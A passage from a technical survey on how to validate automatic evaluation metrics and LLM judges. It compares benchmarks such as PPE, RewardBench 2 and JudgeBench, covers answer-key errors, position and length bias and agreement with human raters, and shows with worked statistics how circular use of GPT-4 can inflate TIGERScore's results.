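The pairs also disadvantage whichever model wrote the answers, because questions that a model answers inconsistently are especially hard for it to judge. On the GPT-4o pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% and GPT-4o scored 57%. On a second set with answers from Claude, GPT-4o scored 54% and Claude scored 45%.

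Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a much larger set. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly.) Half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses Chatbot Arena votes. The other half uses correctness and has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single model. The prompts come from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They dropped prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, and most of those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right.

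They test metrics on these answers in three ways:

- AUC over the answers.
- Accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer.
- How often the metric's favourite answer is right when it chooses from up to 32. More answers make it likelier that a right one is available, but also that a wrong one happens to appeal to the metric.

Some superficial clues remain even when all the answers come from one model. Frick and colleagues included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably favours the longer answer. It scored 50% on maths pairs, the same as guessing, but 31% on coding pairs. Always choosing the shorter program would therefore score about 69%, compared with 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A metric could do well on the coding pairs just by favouring shorter answers.

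*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a metric has to choose the one good answer out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which makes it less likely that a metric learned the answers in training. One part of the set contains questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Unlike ordinary pairs of right and wrong answers, these questions can test whether a metric scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and separates the two groups by more than it separates the correct answers from each other.

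Only 18% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 have accuracy labels in the strict sense, based on a definite answer or a program's check. These are the 183 maths prompts and 160 prompts with checkable instructions. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. For another large part of the benchmark, the team produced the bad answers by having a model answer a slightly altered prompt.

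This may be why metrics rank so differently on the three sets. The scores below come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026):

| Metric | RewardBench 2 | PPE, correctness half | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 54.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 67.1 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7 | 69.2 | 64.8 |

QRM-Gemma beats GPT-4o by 12 points on RewardBench 2 but trails it by 12 on PPE. PPE, JudgeBench and the maths part of RewardBench 2 are better tests of whether a metric recognises correct answers than RewardBench 2 as a whole.

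Most of these models are now old. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for newer judges on PPE's correctness half, including 80.9% for Kimi-K3 and 79.6% for Gemma-4-31B. Newer models are not always better, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 63.0%.

### Instructions that a program can check

Most instructions have no answer key, but a program can check some of them, such as "Answer without the letter u". IFEval, from 2023, is a widely used collection of these checkable instructions, and IFBench is a newer one. Researchers can use them to create accuracy labels for instruction following, as they do for maths.

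A program checks only whether an answer meets the constraint, so a useless answer can pass. Malik and colleagues reduced this problem by checking both prompts and answers by hand. They added a constraint from IFBench to each of 160 user prompts, making sure that it suited the prompt. For each prompt, they then used programs to find one answer that met the constraint and three that did not, and read the set to check that following the constraint had not made the answer worse in other ways.

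Metrics did poorly on these prompts. The best scored 66%, and Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, scored 42%, where guessing would score 25%. On PPE's IFEval pairs, no metric in the main results scored above 64%, where guessing would score 50%. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, so a judge can easily miss a single forbidden letter that a program finds at once.

These labels measure strict compliance and are weak evidence of whether an answer is helpful. They would not have replaced the community ratings in TIGERScore's instruction-following test, because most of its prompts are open-ended. But Jiang and colleagues could have added checkable constraints to some prompts and reported those results separately.

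### Wrong keys and failed extraction

Errors in the answer key can make accuracy labels wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the key for 1,000 random GSM8K test problems with answers from OpenAI's o3 model and examined the disagreements. The key was wrong for 11 problems, and another 9 were ambiguous. The true numbers may be higher, since this method misses any problem on which o3 agreed with a wrong key.

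Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen benchmarks to remove such errors, including GSM8K, whose corrected version is called GSM8K-Platinum. They found that label errors had hidden real failures, and that leading models of the time still got some elementary word problems wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid GSM8K problems that this revision had missed, including some whose answer key treats percentage growth as if the same amount were added each year.

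A few wrong answer keys do little harm if the systems under test make many mistakes. At the error rate found in *KisMATH*, about 15 of the 1,319 keys are wrong. If a system appears to solve half the problems, at most 15 of its roughly 660 apparent failures are correct solutions with wrong labels. But if it appears to solve 97%, it has only about 40 apparent failures, and up to 15 of them may be mislabelled. A metric that rightly gives the mislabelled solutions high scores is penalised for it.

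The filters used to build preference pairs may increase the share of bad questions. JudgeBench and PPE keep questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, and an ambiguous question can produce such mixed results even when the model doesn't misread it.

Extracting the final answer can also introduce errors. *Fantastic Bugs* describes a GSM8K grader that takes the last number in a response as the final answer. If a correct solution ends "so each ticket costs $18 for all 3 children", that grader reads the answer as 3. A grader may also reject "4.00" because the key has "4". These errors can be systematic. If one system often adds a closing remark with another number in it, the grader will mark too many of its correct solutions wrong, and a metric that scores those solutions fairly will look worse.

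Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers, and discarded those on which it disagreed with the automatic grader. They found that formatting had caused the disagreements. Malik and colleagues checked all 183 of their maths items by hand because they considered answer extraction too brittle.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, perhaps because two errors cancel out or a guess happens to be right. *ProcessBench* (2024) measured how often this happens by having annotators check solutions step by step. The sample had 200 solutions with correct final answers for GSM8K and 500 for each of three harder problem sets.

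The last column below shows how such cases affect meta-evaluation. Assuming that half of all solutions have the correct final answer, it gives the tau-b between accuracy labels and a perfect checker of reasoning, which marks a solution "right" only if every step is sound.

| Problem set | Correct-answer solutions with a faulty step | Tau-b of a perfect reasoning checker |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 0.97 |
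| MATH | 18.8% | 0.83 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 0.72 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 0.56 |

The problem is small on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH a metric that found every reasoning error would score far below one that checked only the final answer. Accuracy labels are therefore poor reference judgements on hard problems for metrics such as TIGERScore, which are designed to list errors. The solutions came from models available in 2024, and newer models may have different error rates.

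The step labels themselves can serve as a better gold for such metrics. In ProcessBench's own task, a model has to find the first faulty step or state that there is none. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this test and explains the scoring. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with errors and one on fully correct solutions:

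F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

A metric that never reports an error gets a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0. One that reports errors in most correct solutions, as TIGERScore did with GSM8K's reference solutions, also scores poorly.

Step labels cost much more than accuracy labels because someone has to read every step. Automatically generated step labels are not yet a good substitute. In the 2026 study, a model trained on them had a very low F1.

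### What correctness leaves out

Accuracy labels also measure only the answer. One correct solution may explain each step clearly while another gives only a number, but both are labelled 1. Cao and colleagues note that a response with the correct answer may be harder to read or less complete than one with a wrong answer. A student may learn more from a clear solution with a slip in the last line than from a confusing one that reaches the correct answer.

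People do not always put correctness first. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, someone asks a chatbot whether 1 + 1 is 11. One reply plays along with the joke while admitting that it is mathematically wrong, and the other explains that the answer is 2. Of seven people, four preferred the joke, one preferred the correction and two chose neither.

Their larger experiment suggests that metrics can disagree with a gold score because they weight qualities differently. They had 21 judge models compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. They then kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights for them from each dataset's gold labels. Average agreement with the gold labels on new pairs rose from 66% to 72%. The right weights depended on the dataset. Longer responses tended to win in Nectar, a collection of AI preferences, and to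 lose in PPE's correctness half. A metric that scores low on accuracy labels may therefore detect the right differences between answers but give more weight to other qualities.

Frick and colleagues tested whether correctness predicts what users prefer. They used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same language model, then collected 12,190 votes on the results in Chatbot Arena. Reward models that agreed with earlier human votes tended to produce more popular language models. The ability to recognise correct answers was also a useful predictor, but a weaker one than agreement with votes. Of the five subjects, maths was the best predictor. With only nine reward models, these comparisons are uncertain.

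### The case for accuracy labels

These limits are acceptable for many purposes. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should consider first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. On this view, a right answer should be preferred to a wrong one even if the wrong one reads better. The argument is strong for a tax calculation or a computer program, where a clear but wrong answer may do harm, but weaker for teaching.

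Accuracy labels are also cheap and repeatable. Frick and colleagues used a program to label 81,760 answers, and anyone who runs the same check on the same answers will get the same labels. Researchers can also label answers from new models as they appear. Human judgements of correctness are less consistent, as the disagreements among Krumdick and colleagues' raters showed.

Correctness labels do not depend on any judge's taste. Frick and colleagues found that when they corrected the Arena results for style, correctness predicted the results as well as before, while votes predicted them slightly less well. An answer key is especially useful because judge models often disagree about correctness. When two judges in Cao and colleagues' study chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons on average, but on only 66% of comparisons of final-answer correctness.

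### When models solve every problem

Accuracy labels work only if some answers are wrong. If every solution is correct, all the gold scores are 1 and tau-b is undefined. Even when 99% are correct, a perfect metric that never gives tied scores reaches a tau-b of only 0.14. AUC does not have this ceiling, but it depends on the handful of solutions marked incorrect, many of which may be marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. JudgeBench's method produces no pairs from questions that a model always gets right. GPT-4 already solved 93% of GSM8K, and today's leading models make few genuine errors on it.

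Researchers can take solutions from weaker models, but this tests the metric on mistakes that current models no longer make. They can instead use harder problems, but a correct final answer is then weaker evidence that the reasoning is correct. As the problems get harder, researchers rely more on step labels or experts, so an answer key saves them less work.

A third option is to look for differences among correct solutions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences show which models are stronger. For each half-year, the team used the previous half-year's models as a reference group and selected problems that the group's three best models had all solved. They used only correct solutions to these problems to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder ones. Predictions based on a judge model's pairwise comparisons had about a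 fifth of the error of a baseline that predicted the reference group's average for every new model. Predictions based on scoring each solution separately, as TIGERScore does, were not significantly better than the baseline.

The pairwise method was less reliable in maths than in coding or cybersecurity. In maths, it failed to beat the baseline in tests on early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026. It also underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which solved problems in a way that the reference models had not. Even where the method works, it can show which model is stronger but not which of two correct solutions is better. Researchers who want to test a metric on that question still need someone to compare the solutions.

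## A strong model's pairwise comparisons

No program can check an explanation of why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides, and most model answers to such questions have no votes either. Researchers can still get gold scores by having a strong language model compare every pair of answers to a question and counting each answer's wins. Jiang and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for TIGERScore's long-form test.

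### MixInstruct and GPT-Rank

They took the method from an earlier paper with the same first author. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, built a system that combines the answers of several language models, and they needed to know which answers were best. They assembled 110,000 instructions into a dataset called MixInstruct and had 11 open models respond to each one. For the 5,000 test instructions, they then ranked the responses in three steps:

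1. They formed every possible pair of the 11 responses, which gives 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs per instruction.
2. They showed ChatGPT the instruction and the two responses, and let it choose between four verdicts: A is better, B is better, both are good, or both are bad.
3. They counted each response's wins and ranked the responses by that count.

They call the result GPT-Rank. It required 275,000 comparisons, and they explain that they could not afford human evaluation on that scale. The explanation is convincing, because *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that its annotators needed about seven minutes to compare two long answers. At that speed, 275,000 comparisons would take about 32,000 hours.

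Jiang, Ren and Lin also defend ChatGPT as a judge by saying that it was given the reference answers. But the prompt they print includes only the instruction, its input and the two responses, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT was given the reference answers too. If so, it was often given its own answers, because ChatGPT wrote about 72% of the reference answers in MixInstruct, GPT-4 wrote 21% and people wrote 7%.

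The team used GPT-Rank as the gold for comparing metrics. The table gives some of the Pearson correlations, multiplied by 100.

| Metric | Correlation with GPT-Rank |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 28.7 |
| BERTScore | 32.3 |
| BARTScore | 38.5 |
| SummaReranker | 41.1 |
| PairRanker | 47.0 |

BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to one text when given another. PairRanker, the team's own model, reads two responses together and predicts which is better without seeing a reference answer. The team trained PairRanker to predict which response BARTScore would score higher. It chose BARTScore because it agreed with GPT-Rank better than two alternatives did. The paper describes ChatGPT comparisons only for the test instructions, so the team seems to have made this choice on the same data it used for the final results. The choice was among only three metrics, so the advantage to PairRanker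 is probably small.

### Win counts in the TIGERScore test

TIGERScore's long-form test has 400 questions, each with answers from four systems. Four answers form six pairs, so GPT-4 made 2,400 comparisons if it judged every pair once. Jiang and colleagues describe the procedure in one sentence, without saying whether GPT-4 saw the reference answers, whether it could declare a tie, or which answer it read first. The case for using GPT-4 instead of people is also weaker than it was for MixInstruct, because 2,400 comparisons at seven minutes each would take people only about 280 hours.

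Suppose GPT-4 consistently ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D. A then wins three comparisons, B two, C one and D none. The table shows what happens if one of the six verdicts is reversed.

| Changed verdict | Wins for A, B, C, D | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1, 0 | A, B, C, D |
| C beats B | 3, 1, 2, 0 | A, C, B, D |
| C beats A | 2, 2, 2, 0 | A, B and C tied, then D |
| D beats A | 2, 2, 1, 1 | A and B tied, then C and D tied |

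In the third row the verdicts form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the gold no longer distinguishes the three best answers. A metric that never gives tied scores gets a tau-b of only 3/√18 ≈ 0.71 on that question, even if it ranks all four answers correctly.

A cycle shows that something went wrong, but the wrong verdict in the second row concerns two neighbouring answers and still produces a consistent ranking. Judges are most likely to make mistakes on answers of similar quality, so many of their errors won't create cycles. A low rate of cycles therefore doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

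Random verdicts also often look consistent. The six comparisons among four answers have 64 possible outcomes, and 24 of them give win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. A judge that tossed a coin each time would therefore produce a complete ranking for 37.5% of questions. With three answers, coin tosses give a cycle only 25% of the time, so the cycle rates of 5% to 15% that Jahan and colleagues found for three judge models are less reassuring than they seem.

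Small error rates also compound. If each of the six verdicts on a question has a 0.9 probability of being right, independently of the others, all six are right for only 53% of questions.

### Other ways to turn verdicts into scores

GPT-Rank counts only wins, so an answer that ties all three of its comparisons gets 0, the same as an answer that loses all three. Giving one point for a win and half a point for a tie would fix this, raising the first answer's score to 1.5. ASQA, one of TIGERScore's four question sets, used this scheme for comparisons made by people.

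The rule matters because ties are common. In MixInstruct, Vicuna did at least as well as Open Assistant on 64.8% of instructions, and Open Assistant did at least as well as Vicuna on 62.8%. These shares add up to 127.6%, so the two models must have tied on at least 27.6% of instructions.

Another option is to fit the Bradley–Terry model, which Chatbot Arena uses to rank language models, to the answers to a single question, giving each answer a strength. The fitted strengths make each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number. For win counts of 2, 2, 1 and 1, the strengths of the two better answers are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than those of the other two. Each better answer then has a probability of 0.5 of beating its equal and 0.75 of beating each weaker answer, so its expected number of wins is 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2, which matches its actual count.

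If the judge compares every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers in the same order as their win counts, so it adds nothing to a test like TIGERScore's. It can even fail with win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0, because the unbeaten answer has no finite strength when a higher value always fits its record better.

The model becomes useful when researchers can't run every comparison. If two answers each won one of two comparisons, but one faced much stronger opponents, that answer gets a higher fitted strength despite the equal win counts.

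If a judge reports its confidence in each comparison, researchers can add up that confidence instead of counting wins. The two methods differed little in Jiang, Ren and Lin's results for PairRanker, although they describe adding up confidence as much better. When PairRanker chose the best of several summaries, adding up confidence gave a ROUGE-1 score of 47.39 and counting wins gave 47.29. In a sentence-writing task, counting wins did slightly better on one of the two measures.

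Researchers can also have the judge rate each answer separately and derive the pairwise preferences from the ratings. Eleven answers then need 11 ratings instead of 55 comparisons, and the preferences can't form a cycle. Unlike win counts, ratings can be compared across questions.

A judge that rates each answer separately may give several the same rating. If four answers get 4, 4, 4 and 2, the first three can't be ranked from their ratings. Jiang, Ren and Lin argue that good models' answers often differ so slightly that even people struggle to rate them without seeing them together. A direct comparison forces the judge to choose, but the chosen answer may not be better.

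Scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs can give quite different results, even with the same model. In the TIGERScore test, GPT-4 was also one of the metrics, scoring each answer separately. Those scores had a Kendall's tau of only 0.36 with the win counts from GPT-4's pairwise comparisons. Ties, or pooling answers to different questions, may have lowered this figure, so the scores and comparisons probably conflicted less often than it suggests.

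### The order of the answers

Judge models can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In the worst case, the resulting gold scores look perfect but reflect only the order of the answers. Suppose researchers always list the four systems' answers in the same order, and the judge always picks the first answer in each pair. System 1 then gets three wins on every question, system 2 gets two, system 3 gets one and system 4 gets none. These verdicts contain no cycles and would be identical if the researchers collected them again.

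Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a milder version of this in real judges. They tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most repeatable of the judges they ran several times on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias. When they showed it each pair in both orders, one position won 69% of the time. Asking a judge the same question again measures its reliability but doesn't reveal this bias.

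Swapping the answers does. The table shows how often the verdict changed when Norman and colleagues reversed the order.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The best judges of early 2026 rarely changed their verdicts, while weaker ones changed more than a third of theirs on JudgeBench's difficult questions. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or limited, so they might do better in normal use.

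Researchers can put the answers in random order, which turns position bias into noise that affects all systems equally. This requires no extra comparisons, but the noise makes the reference judgements less reliable. They can also ask for a verdict in both orders and record a tie when the two verdicts disagree. This removes the bias but doubles the number of comparisons, to 4,800 for TIGERScore's test and 550,000 for MixInstruct.

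### The length of the answers

Asking in both orders does not correct for a preference for longer answers, because the same answer is longer in either order. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of such a preference on MT-Bench, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller since 2023, though they tested only one prompt.

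These values are unexpectedly low. The measure doesn't control for quality, so if the longer answers in MT-Bench are often better, even an unbiased judge should show a clear positive correlation. A value near zero could then mean that the judges undervalue thorough answers, or that the measurement is flawed.

*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant length bias in judge models, whereas word-overlap metrics tended to penalise long answers. But Jahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the longer answer in most of its disagreements with human labels. Researchers who use win counts as gold can compare their metrics with a simple word count, as they can with Arena votes.

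### Agreement with human preferences

The case for using a strong model as the judge rests largely on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for which both people and models compared answers. In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Many researchers took this result as justification for replacing human raters.

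Such percentages include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters choosing between two answers at random agree half the time, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

Norman and colleagues report a much larger drop. On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for all 21 of their judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, compared with a raw agreement of 0.849.

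They attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance, which explains less than half of it. A raw agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77 at the chance level of one third that they assume, and 0.70 at one half. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, Gemini's raw agreement of 0.956 should give a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.90. The low kappas on MT-Bench are therefore better evidence that judges often miss ties than that they guess.

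Their results also show that a judge's performance on MT-Bench poorly predicts its ability to recognise correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Between GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5.4 in 2026, the kappa of OpenAI's models rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed at about 0.45 on MT-Bench. Either the human labels on MT-Bench are too noisy to show the progress, or getting better at recognising correct answers hardly helps a model predict people's preferences.

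### Tests on long answers

MT-Bench covers many kinds of request, so it's weak evidence about long-form answers. Fan and colleagues built a test for these, with 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese. The English questions come from the subreddit Explain Like I'm Five and the Chinese ones from exam papers that weren't online. The team chose answers that were hard to tell apart, such as human answers with similar votes or exam marks. Two annotators judged each pair by how well the answers covered the key points in an expert-checked reference answer, and could declare a tie.

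The team then tested 17 metrics, giving the judge models the reference answer too. The table shows how often some of the metrics matched the annotators' verdict.

| Metric | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Three other people, all with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Auto-J, a small model trained as a judge | 66.8% | 51.9% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% |
| ROUGE | 55.5% | 49.7% |
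| Choosing the longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% |

No metric came close to the human result. In a later comparison in the same paper, GPT-5 averaged 62.5% over the two languages, compared with 79.9% for people. Ties caused much of the difficulty. GPT-4o, the best of the seven language models tested on ties, recognised only 9% of the English ones and 15% of the Chinese ones, so researchers who let such a judge declare ties will still get far too few.

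The judges also disagreed with each other. The kappa between GPT-4o and o1-mini was only 0.43 on the English pairs and 0.31 on the Chinese ones, so gold scores for close answers depend heavily on which model supplies them. Technical settings can matter even more. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the English pairs fell from 60% to 3% when the team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Random guessing would do far better, so the model had probably stopped giving usable verdicts. A researcher could easily miss such a failure without reading some of the raw outputs.

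The gap between people and models is probably smaller in a test like TIGERScore's, because its four systems may differ more in quality than the answers Fan and colleagues selected. The three people in the table also followed the same written guidelines as the annotators who produced the gold judgements. All the models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Xian and colleagues found that the type of question also matters. They had people rate 2,079 answers from seven language models for correctness and informativeness, then compared the ratings with automatic scores. Both the people and GPT-4 scored answers one at a time. The table gives the average Spearman's correlation across the seven models.

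| Metric | ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | ANTIQUE (open-ended questions) | WikiEval (questions about Wikipedia pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with a fine-grained prompt | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 was far better than word overlap on open-ended questions but worse on WikiEval, where the answers are more closed and a good answer is likely to share words with the reference. The case for using a strong model as judge is therefore strongest when a question has many good answers. The choice of judge and prompt also mattered on ASQA, where GPT-4o averaged 0.40 and Gemini 2.0 averaged 0.27.

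### When experts disagree

A judge model can't match everyone's preferences if people disagree about which answer is better. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* by hiring experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The experts compared pairs of answers in their own field and wrote a paragraph justifying each choice, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question. The team collected 260 judgements on 140 pairs.

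Two experts chose the same answer about 80% of the time. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues argue that these disagreements reflect different priorities rather than mistakes. One expert may prefer an answer that covers every cause of a disease, while another prefers a shorter one that a patient can follow. On this view, a single overall preference depends on an unstated choice about which qualities matter most, and no one knows how a judge model makes that choice.

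The justifications also show why the choice of human raters matters. The team compared 50 of the experts' justifications with 50 that crowd workers had written in an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 crowd workers. The crowd workers relied more on how concise and specific an answer was. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a judge model that agrees well with crowd workers may disagree with experts about the same answers.

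None of the 12 kinds of automatic metric the team tested reliably matched the human judgements. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts on 68% of pairs, better than almost every metric. When Fan and colleagues later tried newer judges on the expert data, GPT-5 reached 69% and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 74%. With so few pairs, these differences could easily be chance, and they give no sign that GPT-5 captured much more of the experts' preferences than length alone did.

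A researcher can ask the judge separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, and build a gold score for each. Xu and colleagues recommend this approach for both human and automatic evaluation. Separate questions multiply the number of comparisons, but they show which qualities a metric fails to detect.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Disagreement about taste matters less when one answer is right and the other is wrong, but the judge model then has to identify the right one. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by having five models judge the same pairs of correct and incorrect answers that they used to test reward models. Human experts had also marked each judge's own attempt at every question, so the team could separate the questions the judge answered correctly from those it got wrong.

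They ran each judge without a reference answer, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with a correct human-written reference. The table gives the kappa between the judge and the experts for three of the models.

| Judge | Its own attempt was | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
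| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could answer itself but poorly on the rest. A correct reference removed most of the difference. Even the small Qwen model, when given a correct reference, judged answers to questions it had got wrong far better than GPT-4o did without one on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong.

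The missing detail in TIGERScore's procedure therefore matters. If GPT-4 saw no reference answers, its verdicts are least trustworthy on the questions it would have answered wrongly, which are also the ones where a metric's ability to find factual errors matters most. Newer models can answer more questions, so the problem now affects harder questions than it did in 2023.

A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues also had the judges mark single answers as correct or incorrect on questions that GPT-4o could answer, and varied the reference. The average kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers that people had confirmed were correct, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. Having a person check a model's answer therefore gives most of the benefit of having a person write one.

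Unchecked references can be wrong even in widely used benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues examined the reference answers GPT-4 had written for 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. MixInstruct's references came mostly from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so some are probably wrong too.

All four of TIGERScore's question sets come with reference answers, which GPT-4 could have read during its comparisons. But Reddit users wrote the references for Explain Like I'm Five, and some of these answers may be incomplete or wrong. When Fan and colleagues took references from the same subreddit, they had two annotators with relevant expertise check each one and discarded any that either annotator found inadequate.

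## When the gold score and the metric share a source

TIGERScore learned from error analyses that GPT-4 wrote, and its long-form test used GPT-4's win counts as the gold scores. If GPT-4 underrates short answers, TIGERScore may have learned to underrate them too, and that shared error would raise its agreement with the gold scores. This problem, called circularity, arises when the gold score and the metric share a source and so agree partly because they make the same errors.

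Circularity can arise in four ways:

- The same model supplies both the gold scores and the metric, as when researchers test GPT-4's scores against GPT-4's comparisons.
- The metric learned from the gold model's output, as TIGERScore did.
- Some of the texts under test come from the gold model or its relatives. If the gold model overrates those texts, a metric that also overrates them has an advantage.
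- Models with no known connection make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from much the same text.

A reader can usually spot a shared model or teacher in a paper's description of its method. Related training texts are harder to spot because developers rarely disclose their training data. Mistakes common to most models show up only when someone compares the models' outputs with a trusted answer.

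### How shared errors reverse a ranking

Random noise in the gold score lowers every metric's correlation with it by the same factor, so on average the better metric still ranks higher. But if the gold score and a metric share errors, that metric can rank above a better one.

Let q be the true quality of an answer, with a variance of 1. The gold score is g = q + b, where b is the gold model's bias, a consistent tendency to overrate some answers and underrate others regardless of their quality. The bias has a variance of 0.5. Two metrics try to measure q:

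A = q + independent noise with variance 1

B = q + b + independent noise with variance 1.5

The variances are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1.5 for the gold. The covariance of two scores is the total variance of the parts they have in common, so

corr(A, q) = 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71 and corr(B, q) = 1 / √3 ≈ 0.58

corr(A, g) = 1 / √(2 × 1.5) ≈ 0.58 and corr(B, g) = (1 + 0.5) / √(3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.71

A is the better metric, but B correlates more strongly with the gold scores because it shares their bias. This bias increases the spread of the gold scores, which lowers both metrics' correlations with them, but it also accounts for a third of the covariance between B and the gold scores.

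More data makes the wrong conclusion more certain. If the scores are normally distributed, B comes out ahead in about 80% of tests with 25 outputs, 96% of tests with 100, and practically all tests with 400. Collecting the gold scores again doesn't help either, because the gold model repeats its bias. The gold scores in this example are biased even though their reliability is 1.

The gold score is also fairly good. Its correlation with true quality is 1 / √1.5 ≈ 0.82, higher than that of either metric, so a researcher who checked it against careful human ratings might well approve it. Even a much smaller bias can do harm. If B's noise stays the same, a bias with a variance of about 0.15 is enough to make the two metrics tie, although the gold score then correlates at 0.93 with true quality.

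### TIGERScore's GPT-4 loop

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 in almost every step of building TIGERScore. It drafted the error categories, wrote deliberately faulty answers and the error analyses, and filtered out analyses it labelled unreasonable. The training data included about 5,500 long-form question-answering examples from the same four question collections as the test.

The table gives the Kendall's tau of some metrics with GPT-4's win counts, multiplied by 100.

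| Metric | Agreement with GPT-4's win counts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, scoring one answer at a time | 35.9 |
| TIGERScore-7B | 33.9 |
| TIGERScore-13B | 33.2 |
| UniEval | 29.3 |
| BARTScore, best version | 28.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 |
| BLEU | 7.7 |

GPT-4 and its two students are the top three of 19 metrics, as one would expect if the gold score favoured GPT-4's habits. Jiang and colleagues report no human check of the win counts, so the paper does not rule out this bias.

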